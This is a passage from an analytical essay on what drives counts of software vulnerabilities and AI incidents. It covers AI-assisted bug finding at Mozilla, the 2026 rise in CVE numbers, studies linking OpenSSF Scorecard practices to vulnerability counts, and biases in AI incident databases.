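The breakdown of the April figure suggests otherwise. Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws, all of which Mozilla fixed in version 150 of the browser. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by other means, such as fuzzing, which feeds a program random input. Models used inside Mozilla therefore found roughly 345 of the 423, or about 80%. Even the other 78 or so are more than twice the total for a normal month in 2025, perhaps because some of the outsiders also used AI. Mozilla had noticed a marked increase in outside reports over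 the preceding months.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 new findings as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. An attacker would usually still have to combine it with other flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox has several layers of defence. Mozilla also assigns ratings from the way the program crashes, generally without trying to build a working attack.

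Mozilla published details of a dozen of the flaws, including one that had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. The 20-year-old flaw was therefore in every version that Shi and colleagues studied, but their estimate of Firefox's vulnerability density did not count it. Mozilla calls its selection somewhat arbitrary, so we cannot infer the typical age of all 271 flaws from these twelve. But the new search did find flaws that years of fuzzing and outside research had missed.

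Hardly any of this appears in the CVE catalogue. Mozilla groups flaws that its own staff find into collective entries, so the 316 internal findings fixed in Firefox 150 received only three CVEs, one of which covers 154 flaws. According to Mozilla, some other browser makers create no CVEs for flaws they find themselves. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) counted 176 CVEs from Mozilla in the first four months of 2026, up from 73 a year earlier. That is 2.4 times as many, while the number of security fixes in Firefox rose at least fourfold. CVE counts therefore show a sharp rise but substantially understate its size.

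In the Firefox case, Mozilla improved its search methods at the same time as the models improved, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from each. This matters little here, because both raise the probability of detection. It matters more that nobody knows how many flaws remain. Mozilla says there are more to find. If the count now falls, searchers may have found most of what this method can find, as in the depletion example in the previous section. Still, Firefox is almost certainly safer with these flaws repaired than with them undiscovered, particularly since attackers can use capable models too.

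Mozilla also learned from searches that failed. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox, which confines a web page's code, by tampering with shared objects in the privileged part of the browser, and Mozilla had responded by freezing those objects. The new system's logs showed that the models had tried the same route many times and failed each time. Ozment and Schechter had no such record, because a catalogue of vulnerabilities does not list failed attacks.

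### Why the whole catalogue grew in 2026

Vulnerability counts also grew outside Firefox. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosures with attacks. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 new CVEs in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had counted more than 67,000 for the year by late September, and that experts projected 96,000 by the end of December.

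In the first months of the year, the increase mostly had a different cause from the one at Firefox. Gamblin compared the actual numbers with a February forecast by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. From January to April, organisations published 20,293 CVEs, 46% more than FIRST had predicted. Gamblin traced most of the excess to two numbering authorities.

| Numbering authority | CVEs, January–April 2025 | CVEs, January–April 2026 | Gamblin's explanation |
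|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | More staff, and new identifiers for old advisories |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | Identifiers for flaws no other authority had claimed |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | Steady growth in reports from its community |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | More frequent disclosure |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | Partly AI-assisted searching |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | Fewer disclosures about WordPress plugins |
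| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | Other authorities now do more of the work |

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, had long published security advisories under its own numbering and was now going back to assign them CVEs. This backfilling raises the count without anyone finding a new flaw, so in the count formula it raises only the reporting probability. GitHub alone accounted for more than half of the year-on-year growth. According to Gamblin, AI-discovered flaws made up less than 1% of all new CVEs. The decreases in the table are just as hard to interpret as changes in safety. MITRE's count fell because more than 400 specialised authorities now assign identifiers that MITRE might once have assigned.

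Backfilling may not explain all of GitHub's increase. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) quotes a GitHub manager who said that the number of people reporting vulnerabilities more than doubled in the first months of 2026, while reports across the platform rose fourfold compared with the previous 90 days. This is unusually direct evidence of greater detection effort because it includes the number of people reporting as well as the number of reports. If the number of reporters somewhat more than doubled, each filed on average a little less than twice as many reports as before. It is unclear how many of these reports described real flaws, and how many of the new CVEs came from them instead of from old advisories.

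From the summer onwards, the catalogue's growth is harder to attribute to bookkeeping. Gamblin had projected 5,499 CVEs for August, assuming the spring pattern would continue, but Google counted 10,740, nearly twice as many. The two sources count differently (for January, Google has 5,045 CVEs and Gamblin 4,283), but Google's August count is still about two thirds higher than the projection after adjusting for that difference. By late September, the year's total had passed Gamblin's revised forecast of 65,632 for all of 2026.

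Established software companies contributed to this later growth. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted only CVEs from 21 well-known publishers, such as Microsoft, Apple and Linux, and included GitHub only for its own products, which excludes most of the backfilling. In June 2026 these publishers disclosed more than 3.5 times as many high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The Next Web reported that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 a year earlier. It also reported that Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month and credited AI discovery for the surge. VulnCheck calculated that Chrome's disclosures rose by 563% and suspects AI tools are the reason, but has found no confirmation.

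Nobody can say exactly how much of the growth AI caused. CVE records have no standard field for how a flaw was found, and, as Markovic notes, cloud companies often repair flaws that AI has found without requesting a CVE. The reporting probability for AI findings may also be very low so far. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software, and 126 of them had become published CVEs. Some of the rest may be duplicates or mistakes and others may be waiting for repair, but a backlog of this size could raise the count long after the search ends.

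### Objections to the search explanation

The security firm Empirical Security doubts that AI has flooded the catalogue. Its *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* examines the 100 most prolific numbering authorities individually and finds a recent, statistically measurable acceleration at only 24. The others held steady, declined or had been accelerating since they started. The firm also criticises analysts who select a group of authorities, add up their counts and announce a spike caused by AI. Epoch AI's chart is open to this criticism, although its choice of publishers has the advantage of leaving out the largest backfiller.

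The finding that only 24 accelerated is evidence against a uniform flood. It is weaker evidence about how many flaws people are discovering because, as Empirical Security itself emphasises, people have to check and publish each CVE. An authority whose staff can process 50 reports a month will publish about 50 whether it receives 60 or 600. Participants at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July described sharply rising workloads, many duplicate and false reports, and too few people to deal with them. A steady count from an overloaded authority could therefore mean that its reporting probability is falling while its detection probability rises.

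Empirical Security also points out that growth in the catalogue sped up in October 2022, before AI tools could have been responsible. Greig reports that annual submissions to the National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The timing is a good objection to the claim that AI explains the trend, but a much weaker one to the claim that detection and reporting explain it, because people can search and report more without AI. Jerry Gamblin told the CVE Program's forum that more organisations now identify and report vulnerabilities, including some that would previously have gone undocumented.

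The remaining alternative is that there are more flaws because programmers write more software every year. This certainly explains some of the growth. Google's researchers tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 in AI-related software, half of them in frameworks for coordinating AI agents. Much of this software is new, so many of its flaws must be new too, but the vulnerabilities Google tracked make up only 2% or 3% of the year's CVEs. New code is also unlikely to explain why monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, because flaws usually take a long time to be found. In Shi and colleagues' data, half of the vulnerabilities in Firefox had existed for more than 10 months before a patch appeared, and half of those in OpenBSD for more than 15. If other software is similar, most of the flaws disclosed in August already existed in January.

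### Did attacks increase as well?

The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, which is the closer counterpart of AI incidents, also rose. It should have stayed about the same if the additional CVEs had come only from better searching and record-keeping. Markovic reports that Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the monthly averages as 10.5 in 2025 and 18 in 2026, an increase of about 70%.

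The 70% increase can't be compared directly with the doubling of disclosures, because it compares one year's average with the next, whereas the doubling is from January to August. Google's researchers saw attackers exploit about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, which implies roughly 61,000 disclosures in eight months, or 7,600 a month, about 50% above the January figure. The increase over the average month of 2025 was probably larger, since disclosures had been rising through the last months of that year. On Google's data, attackers' use of vulnerabilities may therefore have grown almost as fast as disclosures.

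The increase was steepest for the most dangerous flaws. In 2025, Google recorded that 28 vulnerabilities it rates as high risk were exploited. In the first eight months of 2026 it recorded 75, about four times as many per month. Disclosures of high-risk vulnerabilities also grew, from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to Woollacott. So some of the catalogue's new entries were dangerous, even though Gamblin found that less than 1% of those from GitHub and VulnCheck called for immediate action.

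Other data show a much smaller rise in exploitation. The Next Web reported that VulnCheck, which keeps its own list, logged 495 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. It had logged 884 in all of 2025, so its monthly rate rose by only about 12%. A VulnCheck researcher considered AI-assisted discovery overhyped on the evidence so far. A speaker at the CVE Program's forum likewise said that disclosures were growing much faster than exploitation. VulnCheck's list is several times as long as Google's, which suggests that the two organisations differ in what they observe or what they accept as proof of an attack. Counts of exploited vulnerabilities also depend on detection, because an attack must be noticed before it can be counted.

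Exploitation rose in both sets of data, but only a little in one and a lot in the other. More searching by defenders may itself have contributed to the rise. Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to attacks on vulnerabilities that were already public. Attacks on flaws that the vendor did not yet know about rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month to 11. The researchers think that attackers may be using AI to work out from patches and announcements how to exploit the flaws.

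In one such case, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust. Google's researchers saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure in February 2026, and five more groups within seven days. The flaw had existed before Hacktron found it. Customers were safer once they had installed the patch, but those who had not yet done so were in more danger than before, because the attackers now knew about the flaw.

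## Do projects with better security practices report fewer vulnerabilities?

Researchers have also compared many projects at once to see whether those that follow recommended security practices have fewer vulnerabilities. Nusrat Zahan of North Carolina State University worked on two of the largest comparisons, both of which used the same automated tool to measure practices. In 2022, Zahan and three colleagues found that open-source packages with better practices had more reported vulnerabilities. In 2025, Zahan found the opposite in a much larger set of packages.

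### How Scorecard grades a project

The tool is Scorecard, launched in November 2020 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation. It inspects a project's code repository and scores it from 0 to 10 on each of 18 checks (*OpenSSF Scorecard*, 2022). One check is whether someone other than the author reviewed recent changes. Others look for recent activity, a licence, a file telling outsiders how to report a security flaw, or a tool that proposes updates to dependencies (the outside packages a project builds on).

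OpenSSF weights each check by its level of risk: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. The aggregate score is the weighted average of the check scores. If code review (high) and the licence (low) were the only checks, a project that scored 10 on the first and 0 on the second would have an aggregate score of 7.5. OpenSSF warns that the aggregate score doesn't show which practices a project follows, because many combinations lead to the same number.

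The practices also affect vulnerability counts in different ways. Code review can prevent flaws as well as find them, while fuzzing and automated code scanning only find them. A published security policy makes it easier for an outsider to report a flaw, and an update tool speeds up repairs. A licence does none of these. A regression on the aggregate score combines all these effects in one estimate.

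Scorecard can only detect the evidence that a practice leaves behind. Its code review check doesn't count approvals by bots, and a project with a single maintainer can't pass it, however carefully the maintainer works. Its check for automated code scanning recognises only a few tools, and a project that uses a different one scores zero.

### More reported vulnerabilities at higher scores

For *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan and colleagues started with Scorecard results for 958,547 npm and PyPI packages and kept only the 2,422 for which two public databases listed at least one vulnerability. They counted every vulnerability ever reported in each package, including those its maintainers had fixed long ago.

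Each extra point of aggregate score was associated with 0.5 more vulnerabilities, although the researchers had expected higher scores to go with fewer. After they removed a few extreme cases, the average package had about two vulnerabilities, so each point corresponded to an increase of roughly a quarter.

The score explained only 4% of the variation in counts (an R² of 0.04). The four models that used the individual checks explained at most 12%, and one predicted slightly worse than guessing the average every time. Scorecard is therefore a poor way to forecast how many vulnerabilities a particular package will have. These figures don't refute the statistically significant average relationship, because a practice can have a real effect on counts that vary mostly for other reasons.

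Zahan and colleagues nevertheless recommended four practices as the most important for reducing vulnerabilities: active maintenance, code review, a security policy and branch protection (rules about who may change the main copy of the code). This advice goes further than their models support, because they ranked practices by how much each helped to predict the vulnerability count, and a practice can be a good predictor because it is associated with more reports. This might well be true of a security policy, since it invites people to report vulnerabilities.

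Zahan and colleagues explained the positive sign mainly by popularity. The packages in their sample averaged 72 million downloads in a year and had an average of 427 other packages depending directly on them, so many people had reason to examine them. But the explanation requires high-scoring packages to be more popular than low-scoring ones, which these averages don't show. They had collected download figures but did not include them in the regression. They also mentioned that projects with more developers tend to have more vulnerabilities, and that good practices might themselves uncover flaws. They left open which explanation was right.

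Higher Scorecard scores went with more reported vulnerabilities, even though a quirk in the scoring at the time probably weakened this association. A project with no automated GitHub workflows received full marks on the checks for dangerous settings in such workflows. Neglected packages, which few people search for vulnerabilities, could therefore gain points, which would tend to link high scores with few reports.

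### What happens when every package has a vulnerability

Zahan and colleagues kept only packages with a reported vulnerability, which excluded more than 99.7% of the packages they had scores for. If a practice prevented a package from ever having a reported vulnerability, the researchers would have excluded that package and so not counted the practice's success.

Suppose that good practices halve the average number of reports per package, from 0.2 to 0.1, and that reports arrive independently. Among packages with at least one report, the averages would be 1.10 and 1.05, because nearly all of these packages have exactly one. Excluding packages with no reports therefore shrinks a 50% difference to about 5%.

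In this simple case the selection weakens the association without reversing it. It can reverse it if the packages that do get reports differ in how many they get:

| | 1,000 packages with good practices | 1,000 packages with poor practices |
|---|---|---|
| Packages with any report | 10 | 40 |
| Reports for each of these | 3 | 1 |
| Total reports | 30 | 40 |
| Average over all packages | 0.03 | 0.04 |
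| Average over packages with a report | 3 | 1 |

Good practices are associated with fewer reports overall, but with three times as many among the packages that a researcher would keep in the analysis. This could happen if most well-run packages had no serious flaws, while a few were so prominent that people repeatedly searched them for vulnerabilities. Nobody knows whether the real packages fit this pattern. A regression that included the other 956,000 packages would have helped answer this, although most of their zero counts probably mean that nobody has looked for vulnerabilities.

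*Report Finds OpenSSF Scorecards Are Highly Effective Measures to Assess Project Security* (Magill, 2022) describes a study that did include projects without known vulnerabilities. Magill's employer, the software company Sonatype, trained a model to label projects as vulnerable or not from their Scorecard results alone, and the model was right 78% of the time. Magill doesn't say how many of the projects were vulnerable, so we can't tell how impressive this is. If 78% had no known vulnerability, a model that called every project safe would do equally well. Code review was the most useful check, but Magill doesn't say whether projects with code review were more or less likely to be vulnerable.

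### Fewer open vulnerabilities at higher scores

Zahan (2025) also used Scorecard in a doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation of Security Practices Towards the Enhancement of Software Supply Chain Security*, but changed almost everything else about the comparison. The dissertation covers 145,817 npm packages, including those with no known vulnerability. For each package, Zahan counted the known vulnerabilities that were still open when Scorecard examined it, both in the package's own code and in all its direct and indirect dependencies.

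| | 2022 study | 2025 dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 2,422 from npm and PyPI | 145,817 from npm |
| Packages without a known vulnerability | Excluded | Included |
| Outcome | All vulnerabilities ever reported in the package | Vulnerabilities open now, in the package and its dependencies |
| Adjustment for project characteristics | None | Six characteristics |
| Result for each extra point of score | 0.5 more vulnerabilities | About 18% fewer |

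The six characteristics were the package's age, size, downloads, number of contributors, number of direct dependencies and time since the last change. With these in the regression, the coefficient for the aggregate score was −0.20. The model predicts the logarithm of the count, so each extra point multiplies the expected count by exp(−0.20), or 0.82.

Zahan also used propensity score matching, which tries to imitate an experiment with observational data. Zahan used the six characteristics to estimate each package's propensity score, which is its chance of being in the top quarter by aggregate score. Zahan then paired each package in the top quarter with a lower-scoring one that had nearly the same propensity score, and dropped packages without a close match. Paired packages can still differ, since an old package with few contributors may have the same propensity score as a young one with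 many, but across all the pairs the two groups should have similar ages, sizes, downloads and so on. If the groups are also similar in everything else that matters, the remaining difference in vulnerabilities is the effect of the practices.

The high-scoring packages had on average 5.2 fewer open vulnerabilities than their partners (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 5.7). A regression on the matched packages gave a coefficient of −0.26, which means about 23% fewer open vulnerabilities for each additional point of the score. The high-scoring packages were the top quarter, which began at a score of only 3 out of 10, and the median was 2, so the comparison is mostly between packages with very few of the practices and packages with slightly more.

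An earlier version of the analysis, by Zahan and Williams, gave a coefficient of −1.4. They described this as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point, but their model also predicted a logarithm, so the coefficient means about 75% fewer. Three extra points would then mean over 98% fewer open vulnerabilities, which is hard to believe. Zahan dropped this type of model in the dissertation because the software could not find a stable fit. The −5.2 above also replaces the earlier matched estimate of −1.9.

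Another result reversed between the two versions. High-scoring packages took 75 days longer than similar packages to replace vulnerable dependencies in the first version, but 217 days less in the dissertation. For the dissertation, Zahan added the time since the last change to the list of characteristics and compared the top quarter of packages with the rest instead of splitting them at the median. The reversal shows that the result depends heavily on the method, and the narrow confidence intervals do not reflect this.

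### Do popularity and timing explain the change of sign?

Adjusting for the six characteristics does not explain why the dissertation found a negative association when the 2022 study found a positive one. Zahan also plotted the average number of open vulnerabilities against the aggregate score without adjusting for anything, and the line already fell steeply. Popularity may still explain the positive association in 2022, but something else must explain why the unadjusted association in the dissertation was negative.

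Matching also left some differences between the groups. One sign is that packages with a licence had fewer open vulnerabilities than matched packages without one. A licence sets out what others may legally do with the code and can't prevent or repair a flaw, and Zahan acknowledges that the check isn't really about security. The most likely explanation is that people who add a licence are more careful in other ways, or write different kinds of packages. These differences could also explain part of the association with the aggregate score.

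Other adjustments may have removed some of the differences in security practices under study. Zahan matched packages on the time since their last change, but Scorecard's check for active maintenance also looks at changes, along with replies to issues, during the past 90 days. The matching therefore made high- and low-scoring packages more alike in maintenance, which is one of those practices.

Timing could also have produced the positive association in 2022. Scorecard measures many practices over the previous 90 days, whereas the vulnerabilities had accumulated over each package's lifetime. If a project had three vulnerabilities in 2019 and introduced code review in response, the data would show both the code review and the three vulnerabilities. The dissertation mostly avoids this problem because it compares current practices with current vulnerabilities. But it measures both at a single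 point in time, so Zahan can't tell whether the practices came before the low counts.

### Reported vulnerabilities and open vulnerabilities

The change in what Zahan counted could by itself explain the change of sign, because the number of open vulnerabilities falls whenever someone fixes one.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported per year | 24 | 12 |
| Average time from report to repair | 1 month | 6 months |
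| Vulnerabilities open on an average day | 2 | 6 |

Project A has twice as many reported vulnerabilities as project B, but a third as many open ones. If project A also has the higher Scorecard score, a researcher who correctly counts reports will find that good practices go with more vulnerabilities, while one who correctly counts open vulnerabilities will find that they go with fewer.

The 2022 sample is an extreme case of this difference. Using Scorecard's check, Zahan and colleagues found no unfixed vulnerabilities in any of their packages. A count of unfixed vulnerabilities would therefore have been zero for every package, even though people had reported 5,916 vulnerabilities in them.

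The dissertation's counts of open vulnerabilities also include those in dependencies, which probably make up most of the total. According to Magill, about six out of seven vulnerabilities that affect a project come from indirect dependencies. A project's own code review could not have prevented flaws in code that other people wrote, but its maintainers can avoid them by choosing fewer or better dependencies and by updating promptly. So even if good practices do cause the 18% reduction per point, most of it is unlikely to come from programmers writing safer code.

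Faster repair is a plausible alternative explanation, and the dissertation offers some support for it. High-scoring packages replaced vulnerable dependencies 217 days sooner and outdated ones of any kind 52 days sooner. However, the 217-day figure is the one that changed sign between versions, and it was available for only 15% of the packages. Across the whole data set, packages that took longer to update also tended to have slightly fewer open vulnerabilities, with correlations of −0.3 and −0.4 for the two measures of delay, so faster repair can't be the full explanation. These correlations may arise because packages with many dependencies have both more vulnerabilities to inherit and more reason to automate their updates.

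### A possible built-in link

A further problem for the dissertation is that Zahan obtained the vulnerability counts from Scorecard's own check for unfixed vulnerabilities. A project starts with 10 points on this check and loses one for each open vulnerability, down to zero. OpenSSF classes the check as high risk and includes it in the aggregate score. If the aggregate score in the regression included this check, a package with many open vulnerabilities would have a lower score for that reason alone.

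The effect could be large. For a typical package in the data, the weights of the applicable checks add up to about 67.5, so ten open vulnerabilities would lower the aggregate score by 10 × 7.5 ÷ 67.5, or 1.1 points, which is close to the score's standard deviation of 1.2. About a third of the packages got zero on this check, and they must account for nearly all the open vulnerabilities. On a rough calculation that ignores the six characteristics, the built-in link would make the count about 40% lower for each extra point, even if the practices had no effect at all. Zahan found a reduction of only 18%, so if the link was present in the data, the other practices may have been associated with more open vulnerabilities.

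It is unclear whether the aggregate score in Zahan's dissertation included the vulnerability check. Zahan removed the check from the analysis of individual practices because it measures the outcome, but describes the aggregate as the one that Scorecard computes, which would include it. Combining the dissertation's average result for each check with OpenSSF's weights gives an average aggregate of about 2.8 with the vulnerability check and about 2.4 without it. Zahan reports 2.4, which suggests that the score may have been recalculated without the check. A regression that explicitly left it out would resolve the uncertainty. The 2022 study doesn't have this problem, because every package in it had the same result on the check.

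Scorecard also gave different vulnerability counts depending on how Zahan obtained them. OpenSSF publishes results for popular projects, and Zahan ran the tool on packages missing from that collection. Many projects had a perfect mark on the vulnerability check in the published results, but when Zahan ran the tool on the same projects, it found vulnerabilities in several of them. If the final data set kept the published marks, it understated the counts for popular packages. Popular packages probably also have higher scores, so this undercount would also link high scores to low counts.

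### Why does code review go with more open vulnerabilities?

A higher aggregate score was associated with fewer open vulnerabilities, but some individual practices were associated with more. This was true of code review in both versions of the analysis. In the dissertation, it was also true of branch protection and tools that propose dependency updates.

Zahan interprets this as better detection, and cites guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that a rise in reported vulnerabilities can be a sign of health. That would be reasonable for the 2022 study, but it fits the dissertation's count less well. Scorecard gets that count by looking up a project and its dependencies in a public database of known vulnerabilities. Reviewing the project's own code doesn't add entries about its dependencies, and a known flaw in a dependency is counted whether or not anyone on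 the project has noticed it.

It seems more likely that projects with code review are larger or more complicated, and so have more third-party code in which a known flaw can turn up. Zahan matched packages on the number of direct dependencies, but two packages with five direct dependencies each can have very different numbers of indirect ones. The same may be true of projects that use tools to propose updates, because the maintainers with the most dependencies have the most use for these tools. Maintainers may also install such a tool after discovering a problem.

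Zahan suggests that the results for the aggregate score and the individual practices differ because practices reinforce each other, so that a project benefits more from a coordinated set than from any one of them. This is possible, but testing it would require comparing projects that have two practices with projects that have only one of them. Zahan instead compared projects with high and low aggregate scores, then examined the practices one at a time in smaller, rebalanced samples. Licences and the built-in link could produce the same difference without any reinforcement.

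### Later studies and the missing measure of effort

Later papers have tended to cite these results without repeating the original comparison. *DCI* (2026), which concerns an index of how far to trust a dependency, quotes the increase of 0.5 vulnerabilities per point and attributes it to popularity. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) mentions the approach's limited predictive power. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) lists the attempt to predict vulnerabilities among earlier work, but is about predicting one of Scorecard's checks.

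For a further analysis in *Quantifying the Probability of Flaws in Open Source*, Veracode combined Scorecard's checks with its own data on flaws and information from GitHub, and used a method that keeps only the strongest predictors. Veracode warns that the results are correlations and that some of Scorecard's zeros are misleading.

DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024) used Scorecard to measure whether better-funded open-source projects are more secure, and found moderate evidence that they are, for some general kinds of funding. This is evidence that funded projects follow more of the recommended practices. Whether they also have fewer flaws is unclear, because Zahan's two comparisons gave opposite results on whether projects with higher scores have fewer vulnerabilities.

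Neither of those comparisons measured detection effort. The 2022 study had no data on who had searched each package or for how long, and the dissertation's figures for downloads and contributors are at best rough substitutes for such data. The dissertation's outcome, whether a package has known vulnerabilities in its dependencies, also depends on how hard people have searched those dependencies rather than the package itself, so a package built on obscure, unexamined code can have a perfect record.

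Zahan expects that projects which adopt good practices may at first report more vulnerabilities, because they detect more, and recommends following the same projects over time. Much of the data for this already exists. OpenSSF scans about a million projects every week and keeps the dated results, and the vulnerability databases record when each flaw was reported and fixed. A researcher could find the week a project began to require code review and compare the vulnerability reports from before and after. To distinguish new flaws from old ones that reviewers had just found, the researcher would also have to trace each flaw to the version that introduced it, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD.

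## What makes AI incident tallies rise or fall?

Counts of AI incidents are also rising, and people often take this as evidence that AI is doing more harm. They most often quote figures from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) gives 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from 2023, which implies 149 that year. *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) gives 362 for 2025, a further rise of 55%. The yearly number had stayed below 100 until 2022.

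Both editions took these numbers from AIID. The 362 incidents of 2025 are therefore publicly described events that an AIID editor accepted. They include near misses and unproven allegations, and they leave out harms that the press never reported.

### What the growth from 149 to 362 measures

Reuel thinks the rise probably reflects both wider use of AI and greater public awareness of its effects, and that people who know AI better may report incidents more often. In the count formula, wider use raises the true number, while awareness raises the detection and reporting probabilities. The total for 2025 was 1.55 times the total for 2024. Harmful events could have become 20% more common while the share that people noticed and published grew by 30% (1.2 × 1.3 is about 1.55), or 10% rarer while that share grew by 73%. The second explanation is hard to believe, given how quickly AI use has spread,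 but both fit the count equally well.

The same figures from AIID appear in many places, which makes them look better supported than they are. Booth (2026) used AIID's data directly to report in TIME that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 had passed the total for 2024. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite 149, 233 and 362 under the heading of accelerating harm, and they took these AIID figures from the AI Index. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to sort AIID's reports into categories, so its trends also depend on which reports AIID's editors have accepted.

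AIM is a more useful check because its software gathers news in many languages without waiting for an editor. Stanford HAI reports that AIM's monthly count also climbed steeply, peaking at 435 in January 2026. That is about twelve times the number of incidents AIID was adding each month that winter. The similar trends are good evidence that AIID did not grow only because its editors had more time. But both databases start from news stories, so both would also grow if journalists simply wrote more about AI.

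Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders about AI incidents, so their figures don't depend on news coverage. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. These figures are consistent with some real growth, concentrated in organisations that already had problems. However, business leaders can only report what their own staff noticed, and they would rarely hear about a stranger harmed by a deepfake.

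### How the total depends on the database

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined all three databases. They downloaded the records in early September 2026 and kept only the AIM records in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm. They then merged records of the same event and counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016.

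Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, used the same three databases to collect incidents that affected children.

| | All incidents (Allmendinger and colleagues) | Child-related incidents (Jiao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| From AIM | 6,129 (68%) | 1,143 (86%) |
| From AIID and AIAAIC | 2,872 (32%) | 188 (14%), of which AIID 47 |
| Total | 9,001 | 1,331 |

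When an AIM record matched an incident in AIID or AIAAIC, Allmendinger and colleagues merged it into that incident. The 6,129 are therefore events for which they found no match in either hand-edited database. A researcher using only those two databases would have counted less than a third of the total.

The choice of database also changes which harms look common. Adding AIM to the other two roughly triples the number of incidents but multiplies the number involving children by seven. Someone relying on AIID would therefore probably think that a smaller share of incidents involve children than someone relying on AIM would. Some of this gap may come from the two teams' methods, because Jiao and colleagues also accepted cases with a credible risk of harm, while Allmendinger and colleagues screened such cases out of AIM.

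Both kinds of database have drawbacks. AIM covers more events, but Li and colleagues left it out of their study partly because no human reviews its entries. Stanford HAI prefers AIID for its reliability and stable records, but accepts that it grows more slowly and favors English-language media and prominent cases.

### Editors' time and curiosity

AIID numbers its entries in the order it adds them, so anyone can measure how quickly its editors add entries. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed entries 1153 to 1253 for August to October 2025. Most of the other figures below come from two later editions, one for the winter (Atherton, 2026) and one for May to July (Atherton, 2026). The figure for February to April comes from the gap between the entry numbers in those two editions.

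| Period | New entries in AIID |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |

After three steady quarters, the number of new entries rose by 36%, partly because Atherton became interested in Kosovo. Reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election led Atherton to read the local coverage and then work back through older stories that the foreign press had ignored. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Those 15 account for more than a third of the increase over the previous quarter.

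Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country, at a company or during the three months. For example, another cluster, entries 1487 to 1491, concerns people who allegedly used ChatGPT in connection with violent attacks in Florida, Finland, Israel and Maine. The events date from February 2025 to April 2026, but a chart of entries by the date AIID added them would make them look like a sudden wave of chatbot-related violence in a single quarter.

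Sorting entries by the date of the event avoids that mistake but creates another, because databases keep adding old events. Of the first 122 entries in the May to July batch, 41 are dated within those three months, 78 are dated earlier, and three have no date. At least 37 of the older events happened in 2025, which is about a tenth of the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI had already counted for that year.

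The most recent year in any such chart is therefore always incomplete, which makes growth look slower than it will once editors add the remaining incidents. Stanford HAI notes that AIID continues to revise past years, but HAI's 2026 edition still compares 362 incidents in 2025 with 233 in 2024, the same 2024 figure that Reuel published a year earlier. If both totals were taken soon after the end of the year they describe, they are about equally incomplete, and comparing them is fairer than comparing a recent total with one that editors have had longer to complete.

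AIID accepts submissions through a public form, but a few submitters supply most of its incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the database in May 2024, when it held 657 incidents. Seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of them, if the label "Anonymous" counts as one submitter. Atherton alone had supplied 23%, and the rival database AIAAIC, also among the seven, had supplied 25 incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that the top submitters are current or former AIID editors. AIID's count could therefore be noticeably lower if one or two people changed jobs.

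Incident tallies also depend on funding. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, January 2026) began a series of posts about the AI Incident Database's funding needs. If the database ran out of money, it would record fewer incidents, and readers could mistake the decline for progress in safety.

### Which harms reach the press

According to the AI Incident Database's account of its history, its first collectors searched Google for keywords from known cases and opened the relevant links in the first three pages of results. The incidents they found depended on what Google ranked highly, and therefore on what large news sites had covered.

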